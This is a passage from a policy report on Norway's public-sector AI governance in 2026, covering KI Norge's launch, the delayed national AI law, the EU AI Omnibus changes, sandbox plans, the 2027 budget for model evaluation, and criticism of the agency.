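The government has also changed how it describes the purpose of AI. In the 2026 budget proposal, presented in autumn 2025, it wanted public and private employers to realise the gains from digitalisation, AI and robots as "fewer employees or a reduced need for new hires". In the proposal for 2027, published on 7 October 2026, it instead calls for responsible use that creates value and raises productivity. It also wants employers to work with union representatives to prevent exclusion, loss of skills and unwanted monitoring of workers, according to Rognsvåg (2026), *Regjeringen tar til orde for «ansvarlege» KI-kutt i staten*.

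The change came shortly after the prime minister and the new digitalisation minister, Torgeir Micaelsen, signed an agreement on responsible AI at work with unions and employers. The tone changed more than the policy. In the 2027 proposal, the government still requires state agencies to adopt AI and carry out demanding reorganisations, and still expects automation of routine tasks to let public bodies maintain their services without hiring more people. This is close to the previous year's "reduced need for new hires", but the government no longer openly asks for fewer employees.

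## KI Norge since June 2026: opening, delayed law and new safety tasks

KI Norge opened in mid-June 2026, about two months before the date the ministry had set. It has about a dozen employees and offers guides, examples and advice. The law that would give its AI sandbox legal force will not come before 2027, and by early December 2026 there was no public sign that the sandbox had admitted any projects. The government also wants KI Norge to evaluate AI models and advise on their risks. That task accounts for two thirds of the unit's proposed budget for 2027.

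### Opening and first services

Tung launched KI Norge with its director, Hans Christian Holte. In Teknisk Ukeblad's *Slik blir KI Norge*, she said it would make it easier for organisations to adopt AI if they do not know whether the law allows it, do not know where to start or cannot afford consultants. Public bodies had reported similar needs in Ramboll's survey, especially for legal guidance.

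Holte was director of Nav, the welfare agency, until autumn 2025. He had 22,000 employees and a third of the state budget there, while KI Norge is a start-up-like unit of a dozen people, according to *Hans Christian Holte om kunstig intelligens, Nav-exit og Norges digitale veivalg* (Stenseng, 2026). The article, which introduces a podcast interview with Holte, lists three roles for KI Norge: running the sandbox and giving guidance, following the technology closely, and advising the government on AI policy. Advising the government broadens the job, because the ministry's instructions of June 2025 concentrated on promoting AI and advising the organisations that use it.

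Holte does not want a large organisation. He told Kragh (2026), in the Norwegian School of Economics interview *DIG-partner with new body to promote fast and ethical AI-use*, that he would build KI Norge gradually and work through others. It would be a hub for information and advice, share good examples and draw on academic research. He was thinking particularly of smaller companies, municipalities and state enterprises, which may hold back because they are unsure of the rules. He has little choice but to work through others, since a dozen people cannot advise Norway's more than 350 municipalities one by one.

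Most of what KI Norge offers is therefore on its website. KI Norge's *Artificial Intelligence for Norwegian Public Sector*, a short description of the site, lists articles, documented cases of AI use in public bodies, step-by-step guides and a page on the sandbox. The guides could improve on Digdir's earlier guidance, in which Riksrevisjonen found little on how to apply the principles for responsible AI. The site is aimed at public-sector employees and decision-makers, although the ministry had told Digdir that KI Norge should also serve private companies.

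In November 2026, KI Norge began working with Digital Norway, an organisation that helps companies digitalise. KI Norge can use Digital Norway's course platform, and Digital Norway gets material for its users. The first product is a short guide for people who buy AI systems (Ruud, 2026, *Hva skal KI Norge kunne vise til om tre år, Micaelsen?*). This is a sensible place to start, because a small municipality is far more likely to buy an AI system than to build one.

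In the podcast, Holte said that around 55 per cent of Norwegian companies use AI but only 5 per cent get a real gain from it. If that is right, most companies need help changing how they work more than they need encouragement to start using AI. The public sector has a similar problem turning saved time into results.

### Why the law is late

The government had planned for the Norwegian AI law to apply from late summer 2026. In August, Tung emailed a new timetable to the news agency NTB, whose story appeared in the newspaper Dagsavisen. The ministry would consult in autumn 2026 on the EU's recent changes to the AI Act, and it hoped to present a bill in spring 2027.

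It is unclear whether that consultation had begun by early December. The first one lasted three months and drew almost 150 responses. Even if the second started at the beginning of December, the same length would take it into March and leave the ministry little time to write a bill by spring. The ministry could shorten it, since it would cover only the amendments.

Tung also said the timetable depended on negotiations with the EU about adapting the AI Act and incorporating it into the EEA Agreement. According to the Storting, Norway's parliament, the date for incorporation still seemed unclear in June. The ministry can draft a bill while the negotiations continue.

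The delay means that fewer rules apply in Norway than in the EU. Since 2 August 2026, organisations in the EU have had to tell people when they are dealing with a chatbot, and to label deepfakes and AI-generated texts on matters of public interest. A Norwegian municipality with a chatbot on its website has no such duty under the AI Act. Norwegian companies must still follow the Act if their systems are for use in the EU, although no Norwegian authority can enforce it yet.

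Tung rejected the idea that AI would be unregulated in the meantime. Data protection law, the penal code and copyright law apply to AI as they do to other technology, and she said the delay mainly postponed the rules written specifically for AI. This is true, and the existing rules are already demanding for a public body that handles personal data, but they leave gaps. For example, data protection law covers the use of personal data, while the AI Act also requires technical documentation and human oversight of high-risk systems.

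### What the EU changed in July 2026

The EU's amending regulation, often called the AI Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July 2026. It mainly postpones the requirements for high-risk systems (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, 2026). It also postpones by a year, to August 2027, the deadline for each country to have a national sandbox in operation (amended Article 57, in ai-act-law.eu, *Art. 57 AI Act AI regulatory sandboxes*).

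| Requirement | Original date in the EU | Date after the amendments |
|---|---|---|
| Tell users that they are dealing with a chatbot | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Meet the high-risk requirements for uses such as benefits, hiring and education | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Meet the high-risk requirements for AI in regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
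| Have a national AI sandbox in operation | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |

The recitals to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attribute the postponement to delays in setting up national authorities and certification, and in producing the technical standards that companies need to comply. Other countries were therefore late too. The postponement also makes Norway's delay less serious, because the high-risk requirements could still take effect there at the same time as in the EU if the Storting passes the law in 2027 and the EEA negotiations are finished.

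The original Act required organisations, including public bodies, to ensure that staff who work with AI know enough about it. The amended Act only requires them to take measures to support such knowledge. The authorities in each country must help them, for instance with training, information and examples of good practice. KI Norge already does much of this, so it would be the natural body to take on the duty in Norway.

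The amendments also make it easier to check AI systems for bias. To find out whether a system treats ethnic groups differently, an organisation may need data on people's ethnicity, which data protection law normally restricts. The original Act let providers of high-risk systems process such data for this purpose in exceptional cases, under strict safeguards. The EU has now extended this permission to organisations that use high-risk systems, and to providers and users of other AI systems. One example the EU gives is a tool that scores applicants for public permits. The change could help Norwegian public bodies, but they cannot rely on it until the law is in place.

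The EU also banned AI systems for making child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. It narrowed the definition of a safety component, so AI that only assists users or improves a product's performance does not automatically count as high-risk. Machinery will get separate AI requirements through its own product rules. The ministry wrote its draft before these changes and will have to revise it to include them.

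### The sandbox before the law

According to Dagsavisen, KI Norge was still setting up the sandbox in August. KI Norge does not appear to have invited applications since then, and no accepted projects are publicly known. Digdir had looked at other countries' work beforehand, and Schultz mentions Lithuania, the Netherlands and Luxembourg. The description of KI Norge's website calls the sandbox page "an area for exploring AI tools and capabilities", which sounds more like a place to try out tools such as chatbots than a scheme in which authorities supervise the testing of a new system.

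KI Norge could start with a pilot AI sandbox. The European Commission adopted detailed rules for AI sandboxes on 10 November 2026, and the recitals in Europalov's *Kommisjonens gjennomføringsforordning (EU) 2026/2487* (2026) encourage pilot projects even before a country has formally designated its authorities. KI Norge, Nkom and Datatilsynet could give advice in a Norwegian pilot, but it would lack the legal effects that distinguish the AI Act's sandbox from ordinary guidance.

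The most important thing missing without the law is the right to reuse personal data collected for another purpose. A municipality that wants to train a system on old benefit applications must therefore find another legal basis under the GDPR and Norwegian law, even if it has a place in a pilot.

The protection against fines is missing too. This matters for data protection, because Datatilsynet can already fine organisations that break the GDPR, and a pilot participant would have to rely on the agency's goodwill to avoid a fine. It makes no difference under the AI Act, because the act does not apply in Norway and nobody there can be fined for breaking it.

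The exit report would also be less useful to a participant, because no Norwegian authority yet has a duty to take it into account. A company that exports to the EU could show the report to authorities there, but they would probably not have to consider it either.

Such a company may be better off applying to a sandbox in an EU country. The Commission's rules let any provider covered by the Act apply, including foreign companies that sell AI systems in the EU. Small companies get priority only if they have a registered office or branch in the EU, so a Norwegian start-up without one could have to wait behind those that do.

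Public bodies have more to gain from waiting for the Norwegian sandbox. Under the Commission's rules, they can take part for free, like small companies, unless their project involves exceptional costs. The authorities choose projects partly by how much others can learn from them and how far they serve the public interest. They may also focus on particular sectors for a time, especially in the early years. KI Norge and its partners could select a few common municipal problems, and many more municipalities would then learn from the results than the sandbox has room for. They would have to balance this against the priority for small companies.

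### The 2027 budget and the safety task

In October 2026, the government proposed NOK 45.1 million for KI Norge in 2027, including an increase of NOK 30 million for work on "KI-sikkerhet", a Norwegian term that covers both AI safety and AI security. Ruud summarises the task as evaluating AI models and advising on their risks and which models suit which purposes. KI Norge would do some of this itself and take methods, testing tools and assessments from specialists abroad.

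The figures are a proposal, and the Storting normally votes on the ministries' budgets in December. If it approves them, KI Norge will have NOK 15.1 million left for everything else it does. That is about NOK 1.3 million for each of a dozen employees, so salaries and office costs would probably take up most of it. The government is proposing considerably more money for KI Norge, but hardly any of the increase is for the guidance that public bodies have asked for.

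TEK Norge was dissatisfied with the budget as a whole. It considered NOK 120 million for AI too little to meet the government's ambitions, according to *Tek Norge om statsbudsjettet* (Jørgenrud, 2026). As a trade association for technology companies, it has an interest in higher spending, but the sum is small compared with the NOK 200 million a year that the 2024 strategy set aside for AI research alone.

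The new task reflects growing concern about the most advanced models. Torgeir Micaelsen, who had succeeded Tung as minister by mid-September, said the technology was very powerful and developing very quickly. *Norge vil bidra til KI-kontroll* (Urke, 2026) reports that the government was also working on an AI safety strategy while researchers warned of AI-driven cyberattacks and biological threats. Holte's start was more intense than he had expected. In *Det svimler for KI Norge-sjefen* (Nejad, 2026), he called it "a little dizzying" but meaningful to be in such a central position, and said the work concerned employment, security policy and energy as well as technology.

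### Criticism of KI Norge

Lasse Ruud, co-founder and chief executive of PowerAI, published his criticism in late November. He could see what the government wanted to spend the money on but found it harder to understand what the spending should improve in Norway. He thought the agreement with Digital Norway sounded sensible but asked what it was meant to achieve. He expected little practical effect if the aim was simply to reach more people with guidance.

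This objection is well founded. The ministry set KI Norge no measurable goals in its 2025 instructions, and Holte's own standard is hard to measure. He told Kragh that KI Norge would have fulfilled its mandate if it could make AI seem clearer and safer. The government could make this standard measurable fairly easily. If Ramboll asks public bodies again how well national authorities support them on AI, the answers will show whether the share that feels well supported has risen from 15 per cent, although any rise would also be partly due to other authorities.

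Ruud also considers model evaluation a large task for an organisation that Holte himself describes as small. He accepts that borrowing methods from abroad may be a good division of labour, but asks which part of the work Norway must do itself, and what a municipality could learn from KI Norge that it cannot easily find out today. One plausible answer is how well models handle Norwegian, the Sámi languages and Norwegian rules, which foreign institutes have little reason to test. A small Norwegian unit would probably add little to general tests for dangerous abilities, which require far more expertise and computing power.

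Even a narrow evaluation involves difficult judgements. Ruud imagines a municipality choosing between two models to answer residents' questions. One writes clear answers but sometimes overlooks an exception in the local rules. The other is more cautious and passes more questions to a caseworker. The manager of the telephone queue might prefer the first, while the person who has to deal with the consequences of a wrong answer might prefer the second. Someone at KI Norge would have to choose the tests and decide which errors matter most. Ruud therefore wants municipalities to be able to see how KI Norge reaches its conclusions, so that a few people's opinions do not gain the authority of a national recommendation.

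He thinks the money would be better spent on investigating one model's weakness thoroughly. If twenty municipalities are considering similar systems, KI Norge could spare the other nineteen the work and some bad purchases. The government could then check whether the municipalities received the advice before signing their contracts, and whether any of them changed their demands on suppliers. The proposal suits a small organisation that works through others, and it would give the procurement guide a clearer purpose.

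Ruud's last objection is that Holte has to help more organisations adopt AI while also assessing its risks. He asks whether Micaelsen would count it as a success if ten municipalities followed Holte's advice not to buy a system. In 2025, the government kept promotion and supervision apart by choosing Nkom as the coordinating supervisor. The safety task makes KI Norge responsible for both promotion and risk assessment, but the conflict is milder because KI Norge can only advise.

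In June, five months before Ruud's article, Holte had said that speed and responsibility were not contradictory. This is often true. Many public bodies hold back because they are uncertain about the risks, so a trustworthy assessment could give some of them the confidence to start. If the ten municipalities bought a safer system instead, they would still count towards the adoption targets. But a municipality that concluded it was better off without AI would count against the targets, even if KI Norge's advice had been right. The conflict comes mainly from the targets, and the government could remove it by also giving credit for a well-founded decision not to use AI.

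Ruud's company sells AI, so he has a commercial interest in what the state tells buyers. That does not weaken his main questions, which the government could answer by publishing what it expects KI Norge to achieve.

### A new AI strategy

The government plans to replace its 2020 national AI strategy with a new one in the first half of 2027, according to Jørgenrud (2026), in *Norges KI-strategi er fra 2020. Nå skal den skrives på nytt*. The adoption targets are in the 2024 digitalisation strategy, so they will remain unless the government changes them. The new AI strategy is nevertheless an obvious opportunity to define adoption, or to replace the 2030 target with one for results.

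In September, Haraldsen (2026), a commentator for the trade publication Computerworld, argued in *Norge trenger en ny KI-strategi* that Micaelsen's first task should be to write a new AI strategy. Haraldsen wrote that the minister had to balance Norway's dependence on foreign technology companies against the wish for more national freedom of action. That balance will affect KI Norge, which is supposed to advise on the choice of models. Many state agencies rely on Microsoft Copilot, and a policy of reducing such dependence could make AI adoption slower or more expensive.

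On 13 November, the ministry announced an expert group on what AI means for Norway's fundamental security interests (Digitaliserings- og forvaltningsdepartementet, *Skal vurdere konsekvensen av KI for grunnleggende sikkerhetsinteresser*, 2026). Olav Lysne, a researcher at SimulaMet and professor at OsloMet, leads the eight-member group. It will deliver its recommendations by 1 March 2027 (Teige, *Norway Weighs AI Threats*, 2026). The group could influence which risks KI Norge concentrates on, but KI Norge's safety money is meant for the whole of 2027. Holte may therefore have to hire people and choose tests before the group has reported and the new strategy exists.
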